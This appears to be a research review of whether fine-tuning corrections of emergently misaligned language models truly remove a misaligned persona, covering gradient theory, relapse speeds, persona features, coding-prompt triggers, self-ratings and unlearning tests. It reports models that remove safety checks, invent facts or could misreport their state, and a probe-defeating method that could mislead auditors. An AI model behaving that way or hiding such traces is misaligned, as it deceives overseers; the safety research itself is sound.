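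The standard training loss has a simple gradient with respect to the logits: it is π − p. In a real network, tokens share weights, so raising one token's logit also moves others. A matrix called the kernel describes this coupling. In the simplest case it is the identity matrix, which means no coupling, and one step with learning rate η changes the logits by

Δz = η(p − π)

A small change in the logits changes each probability by Δπ_i = π_i(Δz_i − Σ_k π_k Δz_k). Adding this up over the aligned tokens gives

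ΔP = P(1 − P) · (a − b)·Δz

Now substitute η(p − π) for Δz. Since π = P·a + (1 − P)·b, and a and b have no tokens in common, the result is

ΔP = η · P(1 − P) · [ −P Σa_i² + (1 − P) Σb_j² + (a − b)·p ]

Huang and colleagues call the last term in the brackets the driving force. It is positive when the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones, and negative in the opposite case. The first two terms together are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. The rebound force usually lowers alignment when P is high and raises it when P is low. The increase at low P fits the finding that misaligned models can be corrected quickly.

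The two forces are parts of a single difference, p − π. If the training data matched the model's own answers exactly, the forces would cancel and P would not change. In this simple case, the rebound force pulls P towards the point where P Σa_i² = (1 − P) Σb_j², regardless of its value after pretraining. That point is an even split between aligned and misaligned answers if both are equally varied.

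Suppose two models each give an aligned answer 98% of the time, split evenly between two aligned tokens, and both are then trained on a single bad token. When the fresh model gives a bad token, it is equally likely to give either of two, so b = (0.5, 0.5). The corrected model has learned the training token before, so b = (0.9, 0.1).

| | Fresh model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| −P Σa_i² | −0.98 × 0.5 = −0.490 | −0.98 × 0.5 = −0.490 |
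| (1 − P) Σb_j² | 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.010 | 0.02 × 0.82 ≈ +0.016 |
| Driving force | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Total in brackets | −0.98 | −1.37 |

The corrected model loses alignment 1.4 times as fast, although both models give misaligned answers exactly 2% of the time and would score the same on any test that only counts those answers. An undetected difference in misalignment rates therefore can't explain the faster loss. The models differ in which misaligned answer they would give if they gave one.

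The corrected model's advantage shrinks as training continues, because training on the bad token soon concentrates the fresh model's misaligned answers on that token too. In a step-by-step calculation with η = 0.1, the corrected model reaches a misalignment rate of 10% after about 12 steps and the fresh model after about 15. Savings are a little under 20%, whereas the initial speeds alone would suggest almost 30%.

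The formula for Δz also suggests why correction might leave b largely unchanged. The corrective data contains no bad tokens, so each step lowers a bad token's logit only by η times its current probability, which is tiny once bad answers are rare. Correction can therefore make misaligned answers unlikely long before it evens out the differences among them. Huang and colleagues' account of rehearsal priming, the faster return after longer harmful training, relies on such differences remaining after correction.

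For longer answers, the full formula sums the contributions of every token position, weighting each by the probability that the model produces the tokens before it. Early tokens therefore generally count for more, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' results.

### Why uniform good answers might be fragile

The rebound force also depends on how varied the model's aligned answers are. Σa_i² is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. For the fresh model above, the total in brackets would be −1.47 in the first case and about −0.59 in the second, so a model with one aligned answer would begin to lose alignment 2.5 times as fast as one with ten.

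Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with refusals. They paired the same set of harmful requests with four kinds of safe answer:

- a single sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- one of ten similar sentences, chosen at random
- safe answers written by Qwen3-8B
- the Qwen answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then continued training on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. Models trained on more varied answers reached higher safety rates in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on less varied answers lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. This happened with both unsafe answers and Alpaca. The theory predicts the Alpaca result because data unrelated to safety should leave the rebound force largely unopposed.

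The four sets differed in more than variety. The stock refusals are single sentences, while Qwen's answers are probably much longer. Rao and colleagues found that answer length alone could make a correction look durable, so the cleanest comparisons are between the sets with one and ten stock sentences, and between the plain and restyled Qwen answers. The safety test also reused the training requests, so it mostly measured how well models retained the refusals they were trained on.

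Huang and colleagues had also used Alpaca for the brief instruction training at the start, so returning to it may have revived a habit of compliance, which would be a driving force against refusal. Text that the models had not seen in training, and that does not show an assistant obeying requests, would isolate the rebound force better.

The experiment also concerned refusals, and no one has run the same test on emergent misalignment. If the result carries over, a correction built from varied good answers should last longer than one built from a few stock phrases. This might partly explain why correction by reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own varied answers, lasted longer than supervised correction on GPT-OSS-20B. But Huang and colleagues derived the two forces for supervised training only, and He and colleagues did not measure how varied the answers were.

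### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only for small steps, because it leaves out effects that grow with the square of the learning rate or faster. It also assumes that the kernel stays roughly constant throughout fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this assumption for short supervised runs that update all the weights of a base model. Most experiments on emergent misalignment instead train adapters on post-trained models.

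For a language model, the kernel and the distributions a and b are too large to measure, so the experiments test the two forces only indirectly. The kernel matters especially for emergent misalignment, because training on insecure code can affect advice about marriage only through the coupling between tokens that the kernel describes. The theory takes that coupling as given.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the first update has almost no effect on it. A theory of small steps can miss this, because the curvature of the training loss can bend later updates into the few directions where safety is sensitive. Under the paper's assumptions, the decline in alignment grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the minimum decline by 16. A test after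 a few steps could therefore find no damage and still be a poor predictor of later safety.

This pattern does not fit every case. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, most of the damage came in the first ten steps, which looks more like a large early push than a slow build-up.

### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ on what remains in a model after correction, so they also differ on when a corrected model should relapse faster than a fresh control.

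| Account | What survives the correction | Return under re-exposure | Effect of unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | The disposition, beneath a small change | Fast, but faster than a fresh control only if the harmful training added something or the new wrapper is thinner | May remove the wrapper |
| First few tokens | Bad continuations after a bad opening | Fast, especially if the correction is shallower than the original post-training | Brings the behaviour back if it changes how answers begin |
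| Elasticity | The pull of pretraining | No reason for a corrected model to be faster than a fresh one | Moves the model towards its pretrained state, which may be less malicious |
| Alignment dynamics | A preference for particular bad answers | Faster than a fresh control, and more so after longer harmful training | Gradual loss, quicker if the good answers are uniform |

Rehearsal priming favours the alignment-dynamics account, which predicts that the length of harmful training has an effect. A wrapper could also explain it if longer training strengthened the underlying disposition. Elasticity alone could not explain it, but elasticity fits the reasoning-problem experiment on GPT-OSS-20B fairly well.

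None of the accounts by itself predicts the insecure-code result, in which several corrected models relapsed more slowly than a control. The result is consistent with the formula if correction makes the good answers varied enough to outweigh a remaining preference for particular bad ones. A corrected model could then keep a trace of its harmful training and still have negative savings.

Comparing runs with the same history would help to separate these explanations. If the persona returns mainly through the opening words, penalising changes to the first five tokens during re-exposure should nearly stop it, as it did for the loss of refusals. If a preference for particular bad answers drives the return, training on a different kind of bad advice should speed up relearning less than the original data does, because the model hasn't practised those answers. If the correction is a wrapper around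 a general malicious character, both kinds of data should speed up relearning by a similar amount.

A model may also relapse by a route unrelated to anything the correction left behind. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a chosen set of internal features during harmful fine-tuning. Broad misalignment was low after one pass through the data but returned with further passes. Experiments that froze the later layers and swapped in activity from the original model suggested that it returned through other directions in the same layer, which the chosen features did not fully cover. If a corrected model can also become misaligned again by a new route, it may take as long as it did the first time, and its relearning speed would not show whether the old route was still there.

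## Traces found in a corrected model without retraining it

A corrected model can become misaligned again for reasons unrelated to its earlier misalignment, so a relapse is only indirect evidence of what the correction left behind. Researchers can also look for traces directly, either inside the network or with prompts chosen to bring them out. Three studies that did so found traces in at least some corrected models. The amounts varied, and none of the teams then re-exposed the models, so it is unclear how well such traces predict the persona's return.

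### A feature that stays partly active

Wang and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after correction. The autoencoder takes the list of numbers x with which the network's middle layer represents one token, and approximates it as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's activity on the token. Only 64 of the 2.1 million features are active on any one token, which makes it easier for a person to work out what each one responds to. To see what a round of fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's activity in the fine-tuned model over a set of test conversations and subtracted the original model's average.

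On this measure, the toxic persona feature alone separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues corrected the model trained on insecure code, the feature's activity fell along with the misalignment rate. But when the corrective data was good health advice, its activity did not return to the original model's level, even though misaligned answers had almost disappeared.

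The health advice probably did not cause the remaining activity, because models trained only on correct advice fell on the aligned side of the divide. The remaining activity is also consistent with this model's tendency to write insecure code more often than the model corrected with secure code. It may not be permanent, because a longer correction might have lowered the feature further. If *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* is right that harmful training can also make the model's characters less distinct, some of the remaining activity could reflect that damage rather than a malicious character that could return.

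One result suggests that a raised toxic persona feature can affect behaviour even when a model passes the usual misalignment test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding problems, and the resulting model passed their main misalignment test despite having this feature raised. On other tests, it was more likely than a control trained on honest solutions to answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools, remove safety checks, and invent facts about events after its training data ended. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o increased the last two behaviours. Nobody has run the same tests on the model corrected with health advice.

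The leftover activity could also speed up a relapse. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o and found that this lowered the model's training loss on every set of bad advice and raised it on almost every set of good advice. A corrected model in which the feature is still partly active may therefore assign slightly higher probability to bad advice, and so have slightly less to learn if it is trained on such advice again.

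Harmful training also weakens features associated with good behaviour. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses the same autoencoder to examine the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several of these respond to explanations, answers and practical advice. The feature whose activity fell most, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, is especially active at the marker that opens every assistant message. Strengthening it in the misaligned models brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%.

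Many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers weakened them in the original model. By contrast, the toxic persona feature could both cause misalignment and restore good behaviour. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

This experiment is a clear example of an overlay. Steering changes the network's activity but not its weights, so all the changes that harmful training had made to the weights were still there when misalignment fell below 1%. Corrective training could do something similar by strengthening the assistant features without fully weakening the toxic one. The post does not report how active the assistant features are after corrective training, so it is unclear whether this happened with the health data.

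### Prompts that resemble the bad data

Internal features are hard to measure in a closed model, but anyone can change the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, which paired real user requests with answers from GPT-4.1. They then asked the eight usual open questions, both with nothing added and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The template made the conversation look more like the insecure-code data.

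After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues describe 0.41% as ten times the ordinary rate, but elsewhere they give that rate as 0.1%, which would make it about four times. The exact ratio means little because 0.41% is only about ten answers, given 100 answers per question and three training runs. In the corrected model whose results they show question by question, the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

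The finding is more convincing than those few answers suggest because Dubiński and colleagues obtained consistent results when they corrected the model with the Alpaca instruction dataset, and they also replicated the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. The experiment lacks a control model trained first on secure code and then on the same chat examples, which would show whether the sequence of fine-tuning runs alone can cause a little misbehaviour under a coding prompt.

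The remaining misalignment is small compared with what Dubiński and colleagues found when they mixed good and bad data. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. The model corrected afterwards had about a fiftieth of that second rate. In a mixture, bad examples appear until the end of training, so the model can learn to behave badly around code and well in conversation. When the chat examples come last, nothing reinforces the bad habit, and it probably fades even in contexts that the chat data never covers.

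The same method exposed misalignment in the teaching-purposes control from the original insecure-code study, which had seemed free of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that control's data seven times and wrapped the test questions in a similar request for class materials. The misalignment rate averaged 7.1%, but was almost zero when the questions were asked plainly. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of question, so the wrapping alone did not cause the effect. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

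These results favour a narrower kind of overlay, in which the correction works in ordinary conversation but not in contexts close to the original bad data. Retraining on insecure code puts the model back in such a context, so a corrected model might match a fresh control on plain questions and still have a head start on the re-exposure examples.

### How corrected models describe themselves

Fine-tuned models can often describe habits that their training examples never named. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether correcting a model changes these descriptions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then corrected each model with the right answers to the same trivia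 questions or with secure code.

The models rated themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and trusted or feared. Some questions asked for a direct choice or a number. In a less direct method, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 after harmful training and 0.19 after correction.

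Vaugrante and colleagues also measured how harmful the models' answers were and what the models chose when asked about their intentions in hypothetical situations. The table shows the averages over the three model sizes.

| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, corrected | Code, misaligned | Code, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
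| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The models' self-descriptions broadly followed their behaviour. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmful answers and self-ratings was 0.79. But in the corrected trivia models, stated intentions recovered almost completely while the answers remained much more harmful than the original models' average of 0.07. Asking these models about their intentions would have missed most of the remaining harmful behaviour.

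The harmfulness figures are much higher than those of Wang and colleagues partly because the test is more sensitive. Vaugrante and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the worst. If a model gives a bad answer 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be bad. The test therefore detects rare behaviour well, but it also picks up weaker refusals, because many of the prompts ask for insults, stereotypes or help with crime, and even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse such requests. Without a GPT-4.1 trained only on correct answers for comparison, it is unclear how much of the remaining harm comes from the persona and how much from weaker refusals.

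The effect of correction also varied widely between models. In the full-size trivia model, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but in the nano code model it went from 0.21 to 0.23. The nano models were trained with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 instead of 2, so their correction may have been too weak.

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned as a trained habit, without examining itself. They also warn that a deceptive model could misreport its own state. Self-ratings are therefore the weakest of these three kinds of trace, though they are easy to collect.

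### A persona older than the misalignment

All three studies compare a corrected model with the original, so it matters what the original already contained. If the persona was present before the harmful training, finding it in a corrected model does not show that the correction failed.

Nadaf gives the strongest evidence that the persona was there. He extracted the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and showed that blocking them prevents broad misalignment. Several controls make the result more credible. About 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside the directions for writing style, which he had extracted in the same way. The persona directions overlapped with the direction of the model's ordinary assistant character, so blocking them might have worked by disrupting the assistant. But when he removed that overlap and repeated the experiment, the misalignment rate was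 still zero. Adding a random direction of the same size to the untouched model produced no misalignment.

The directions matter less once the model is misaligned. When Nadaf blocked them after harmful training had finished, misalignment fell by only about 36%. Harmful training may therefore use a character the model already has and also build other ways of expressing it. If so, correcting only the original directions would leave much of the misbehaviour untouched.

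Rao and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests rather than a stable change in the model's representations. Nadaf objects that Rao and colleagues' internal evidence compares successive saved adapters without showing how similar they would be by chance, and that they did not test this evidence by intervening in the network. His objection is fair, but his own results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and he could not show whether the persona came from pretraining or post-training.

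Work on other models suggests that persona directions form during pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed the directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy through the training of OLMo-3-7B. The directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and were refined later, but even the early versions could steer the post-trained model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that a persona direction was readable in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, before post-training. A classifier using it scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and controls with shuffled labels scored at chance. Because modern pretraining data may include text written by aligned models, they claim only that the persona predates post-training.

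Drake and Eberstadt also took a persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to a second model that shared only the first one's pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but would be hard to explain if each harmful fine-tuning run created a new persona.

### When training makes use of the persona

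Harmful training can fail to activate a persona that is available in the model. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code using either low-rank adapters of rank 32 or full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with the adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They ran both methods with four random seeds and paired each with a secure-code control. Only the adapter runs produced clearly more misalignment than their controls.

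Consistent with the behaviour, adapter training on insecure code moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. As adapter size increased, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little room to build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it uses an existing misaligned persona that fits the data, whereas larger updates can learn the narrow skill by itself.

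Full fine-tuning can cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. Wang and colleagues also misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code. Whether the persona is involved therefore depends on the combination of model, data and training method.

Drake and Eberstadt trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B fully on bad medical advice while pushing its internal activity away from the persona direction. Surprisingly, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs (the first run alone reached 51.2%). Pushing equally hard along random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, at or below the baseline, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

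Their explanation is that pushing the model away from the persona added to the pressure to acquire it, so the model learned to rely on it even more. Nadaf's blocking experiment had the opposite outcome, but blocking prevents the network from using a direction, whereas pushing leaves it available to compensate with. When Drake and Eberstadt also tried blocking, during adapter training on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. All of these experiments took place during harmful training, so they do not show how the same methods would work in a correction. They are still a reason for caution about corrections that only suppress a feature's activity during training, because the weights may learn to compensate.

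### What a correction can be expected to restore

If the persona comes from pretraining, erasing it completely is probably the wrong goal. A model that could not represent a malicious person at all would be worse at writing a villain, and perhaps at recognising a scam. Nadaf measured part of this loss. When he stopped a harmful fine-tuning run from changing the weights most closely tied to the persona, the model's broad tendency towards misaligned answers fell, but its ability to portray a capable bad character on request also fell sharply, from 9.31 to 3.50 on his log-probability scale. The same restriction on random weight directions left that ability almost unchanged, at 9.56.

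A more reasonable aim is to return the model to its state before the harmful training, when the persona was present but rarely appeared. By this standard, correction is a complete success if the toxic persona feature is as active as in the original GPT-4o, and the health-corrected model fell short only by the feature's activation above that level. The same reasoning applies to relearning, where the fresh control already has the persona.

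Nadaf also devised a test for persona removal that needs no training. He adds the persona directions to a model's activations at increasing strength and records the strength at which its preference for misaligned answers begins to rise. If an intervention had removed the persona, bringing it back should take more strength. He tried this after editing the weights to delete the persona directions, and the misaligned preference returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. When he extracted the directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the space he had tried to clear. The test could also show whether the persona is easier to bring out in a model corrected by fine-tuning than in the untouched model.

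The original model is a good target for correction but an imperfect control for these measurements. Drake and Eberstadt found that every fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B had moved back towards the base model, and by a similar proportion whether it was trained on secure or insecure code. Some of the difference between a corrected model and the original is therefore due to fine-tuning in general. Comparing the corrected model with one given the same number of harmless fine-tuning runs would help to separate this general drift from the remaining effects of the harmful data.

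### Traces and relapse

The traces agree with the retraining evidence that correction often leaves something behind, but they do not closely match how fast models relapse. Wang and colleagues found signs that secure code undoes insecure-code training more thoroughly than health advice does. If so, a model corrected with secure code should resist re-exposure better. He and colleagues saw no sign of this advantage in GPT-OSS-20B, though their model and corrective data differed from those of Wang and colleagues. After re-exposure, the model corrected with secure code was slightly more misaligned than the one corrected with general safety answers.

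Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring a trace and a relapse in the same experiment. But the leftover preference for the old bad answers in their corrected models did not clearly grow with the length of the harmful training, so it cannot fully explain why longer training led to faster relapse. A model may also carry a trace and still relapse slowly, since several of the corrected models in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment took longer to become misaligned than the apparent control.

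Adding a coding-style prompt to these experiments would take little extra work. In a study by He and colleagues, training on 6,000 reasoning problems did not bring back the insecure-code persona, but they tested for it with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues' corrected GPT-4o also showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions.

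## Relearning in networks whose history is known

Researchers cannot directly confirm that a corrected GPT-4o has lost its misaligned persona, so they cannot check whether its relearning speed is a reliable sign of whether the persona remains. That check requires a network that researchers taught something specific at a known time and then trained or edited to stop using it. Five studies from 2026 come close to this, using grammar rules, a spoken language and facts. None of them tests a persona, but some include controls that the persona experiments lack.

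### Grammar rules that go quiet before they fade

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each 16-token sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule at the top level, the root, expands that symbol into two, rules at the next level expand each of those into two more, and so on through four levels. In the main experiment, each of 24 symbols had six interchangeable expansions at every level.

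After a million training steps, the researchers deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. Nothing penalised the deleted expansions, but their share of the network's output fell from a half to almost zero, first at the bottom level and last at the root.

However, the network could still process the deleted rules. When a deleted rule appeared in the context, the network's internal activity was almost the same as for a kept rule with the same meaning, and it predicted the next token about as well. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

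The loss of the behaviour and the loss of the internal representation depend differently on the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly η per step. If the changes keep pointing the same way, a weight takes about d/η steps to move a distance d. If their signs are random, it moves only about η√t in t steps, so covering the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the loss of the behaviour followed the first rule and the loss of the representation followed the second. This is good evidence that training removes the behaviour directly, while the representation wears away through accumulated noise.

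A learning rate three times lower therefore makes suppression take three times as long, but the loss of the representation nine times as long. A network corrected at a lower learning rate would spend longer in the state where the behaviour is gone but the representation is intact. Jain and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate could change the underlying computation is consistent with this.

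To measure relearning, the researchers took copies of the network from different points in the restricted training and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the training steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in use at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar. The control was the same network trained on the full grammar from random weights.

| Level of rule | Return soon after suppression | Return after the representation had gone |
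|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | Slower than the control | Slower than the control |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 4 (root) | Faster, by the largest factor | Still faster |

The results at levels 2 and 3 are consistent with relearning speed tracking erasure, but those at the bottom level are not. A network with random weights learns the bottom-level rules within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned network has to undo the suppression first, so its savings are negative even though its representation of the rules is intact. A persona that can appear after about 40 steps may have more in common with the bottom level than with the root.

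Relearning also slowed before the representation began to fade. Continued training kept making the deleted rules less probable, so relearning had more to reverse. A slow return can therefore reflect deep suppression, which may apply to the corrected GPT-OSS-20B models that relapsed more slowly than their apparent control. However, the grammar result comes from one random seed.

### A better control, and a language that was really lost

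A network with random weights is a weak control because it has learned none of the grammar, so some of the fine-tuned network's advantage at the higher levels could come from the rules it still used. Luo and colleagues included a control that avoids this problem in a second experiment. They trained a 34-million-parameter language model on documents that switched randomly between English and French sentences, then continued training it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100.

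They then returned copies of the model to bilingual text. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onwards needed far more training, nearly as much as a model that had only ever seen English. All the copies had stopped producing French, so a test of their output would not have told them apart. The early copy had kept its French and the later ones had lost most of it, by the standard of removal used for dangerous capabilities.

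The English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights did. If the later copies had been compared only with the random network, their measured savings would have included the benefit of knowing English.

One thousand steps in this experiment is about 33 million tokens. The corrections of misaligned models described earlier used between about a hundred and a few thousand examples. If a persona fades in the same way, most of those corrections probably stopped while the representation was still intact. The comparison is loose because the models and learning rates differ. Also, when Luo and colleagues trained larger code models to drop certain formatting styles, the two timescales separated clearly only in some cases.

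Long training is also a crude method of erasure, because the noise has no target and can damage anything that the new data does not exercise. Two adjustments in the grammar experiment changed the speed of erasure without changing the initial suppression. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, sped up erasure when it was strong enough. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it. Developers who use such a pull to protect a model's general abilities may also be protecting whatever the correction has suppressed.

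### A first language in a speech model

Children adopted abroad can lose their first language completely and still relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues reproduced this in speech-recognition models with 109 million parameters (*Lost but not erased*, 2026). They trained a model on German recordings for 8,400 updates, switched it abruptly to French, and later taught it German again. They also ran other pairings of German, French and English.

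The model lost its German within 4,000 updates of the switch. It predicted the next word fragment correctly 25.9% of the time, against 25.4% when it received scrambled input in place of the audio. Its French became as good as that of a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

When German training resumed, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. The second comparison controls for the possibility that any earlier language helps with a new one. By these figures, learning English first saved only about 2% of the steps, so nearly all of the advantage came from the earlier German.

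The relearning test was more informative here than looking inside the models. Plantinga and colleagues measured how closely each model's internal activity on German speech still resembled that of a German-only model. The resemblance was 8.3% for the models that had once learned German and 6.3% for those that had learned English first, and the margins of error overlapped widely. From that measure alone, they could not tell a trace of German from general familiarity with related languages.

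The resemblance was concentrated in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process sound before anything like a phoneme has formed. To test whether those layers also carried the relearning advantage, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the once-German and French-only models. Swapping the earliest group shrank the advantage most. The abstract says the advantage disappeared, but it is safer to conclude only that the earliest layers contributed most to it. The researchers suggest that early layers resist change because all the later layers depend on them.

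Longer first-language training did not always leave a larger trace. On average, the resemblance peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then slowly declined, although it kept rising in one of the four pairings tested. Huang and colleagues found that longer harmful training led to a faster return. The two results need not conflict, because the speech study reported resemblance, but not relearning speed, for each length of exposure.

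### Facts that cost less the second time

The first language had disappeared from the speech models' output. Zhou's model only partly forgot the invented facts it had learned, but Zhou measured savings, the extra gain from relearning, at many points during the new training. The model's advantage on facts it had once learned shrank to about 0.4 in log-odds after roughly 100 steps, then partly recovered without any reminder. Savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 in log-odds from step 50 to step 250. Forgetting at the output was therefore a poor guide to how easily the model would relearn.

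The benefit peaked after about two updates of relearning and had almost vanished by the sixteenth, so comparing the models only at the end of retraining would have missed it.

Part of the 18% saving may still come from practice at answering the question rather than from the fact itself. Zhou's model trained on wrong answers showed no saving, but a wrong answer also competes with the right one, which could have cancelled a real benefit from practice. The same problem arises with misaligned models, because a model that once gave bad financial advice has also practised giving financial advice.

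### Secrets that return in one to three steps

Counting steps is much less useful when the material is very quick to learn. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a transformer of about 810,000 parameters to complete one sentence containing a secret, then edited its weights so that it no longer did. They then trained it directly on the secret and counted the steps until the secret's probability exceeded 90%.

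Recovery took one step after an edit to the network's attention weights, two after an edit to its embeddings, and three after an edit to its feedforward layers or to both attention and feedforward weights. The unedited model took two, and Rupa and Andy do not explain why it needed any when it already gave the secret with near certainty. They did not time a network that had never seen the secret. If such a network learns the sentence in three steps, none of the edited models shows any savings.

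The embedding result is another reason for doubt. Rupa and Andy looked for memorised text with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity. Deleting the embeddings of the secret's tokens was the only edit they found that both stopped the network from recalling the secret and reduced the probe to chance accuracy. If the relearning test used the same edit, the network relearned the secret just as fast even when the probe could not detect it.

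Training on unrelated background text did not restore the secret. Over 50 steps, the edited model never gave it a probability above 0.26%, and a network with random weights stayed below 1.6%. This is weak evidence of erasure, because the background text never contains the secret and so does little to train a network to produce it.

Rupa and Andy also built a clean reference model for their probe, using a larger set of secrets. This model saw the same prompts with a new random ending each time, so it never memorised any of them. They trained the memorising network to imitate the reference model. The imitator stopped producing the secrets and predicted other text as well as the reference model did. But the probe could still pick out the memorised prompts 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% in the reference model. They did not measure how fast the imitator relearned the secrets, but Lee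 and colleagues found that a bilingual model trained to imitate an English-only one still relearned Korean faster.

One method trains a network so that a probe can no longer read whether text is memorised. In the small network, it pushed the probe's accuracy down to 19%, where guessing gives 50%. Reversing the probe's answers gives 81% accuracy, so the information is still there, though an auditor might mistake the low score for thorough erasure. If the information had gone, accuracy would have settled near 50%. Relearning much more slowly than a fresh control is a similar warning that a network may have kept the information.

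### Erased knowledge in larger models

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased 18 topics, such as Harry Potter and baseball, one at a time from two released models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The history is less certain here, because the models learned about each topic from ordinary pretraining. Most erasure methods change a model's deeper layers. Their addition, EMBER, edits the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. It looks for components that a topic's tokens share and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings.

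They then followed Deeb and Roger's test and trained the edited models on paragraphs about the topic that left out the answers to the test questions. The table shows Llama's average accuracy on four-option questions. Guessing scores 25%, and the unedited model scored 84.4%. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on text about the topic, CRISP trains the model to suppress features linked to the topic, and SNMF removes such features directly from the weights.

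| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The two RMU rows are the clearest case. Both models scored at about the level of guessing after erasure, but after the same retraining one scored 23 points higher than the other. As with the two languages, models with equal scores differed greatly in what they could recover.

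The lower figures are harder to interpret because Suslik and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never learned the topic. Such a model would also learn something from the paragraphs, so 35% could be close to complete erasure or well short of it. They also report accuracy after a fixed amount of training instead of the number of steps needed to reach a chosen level, so savings cannot be estimated from their results.

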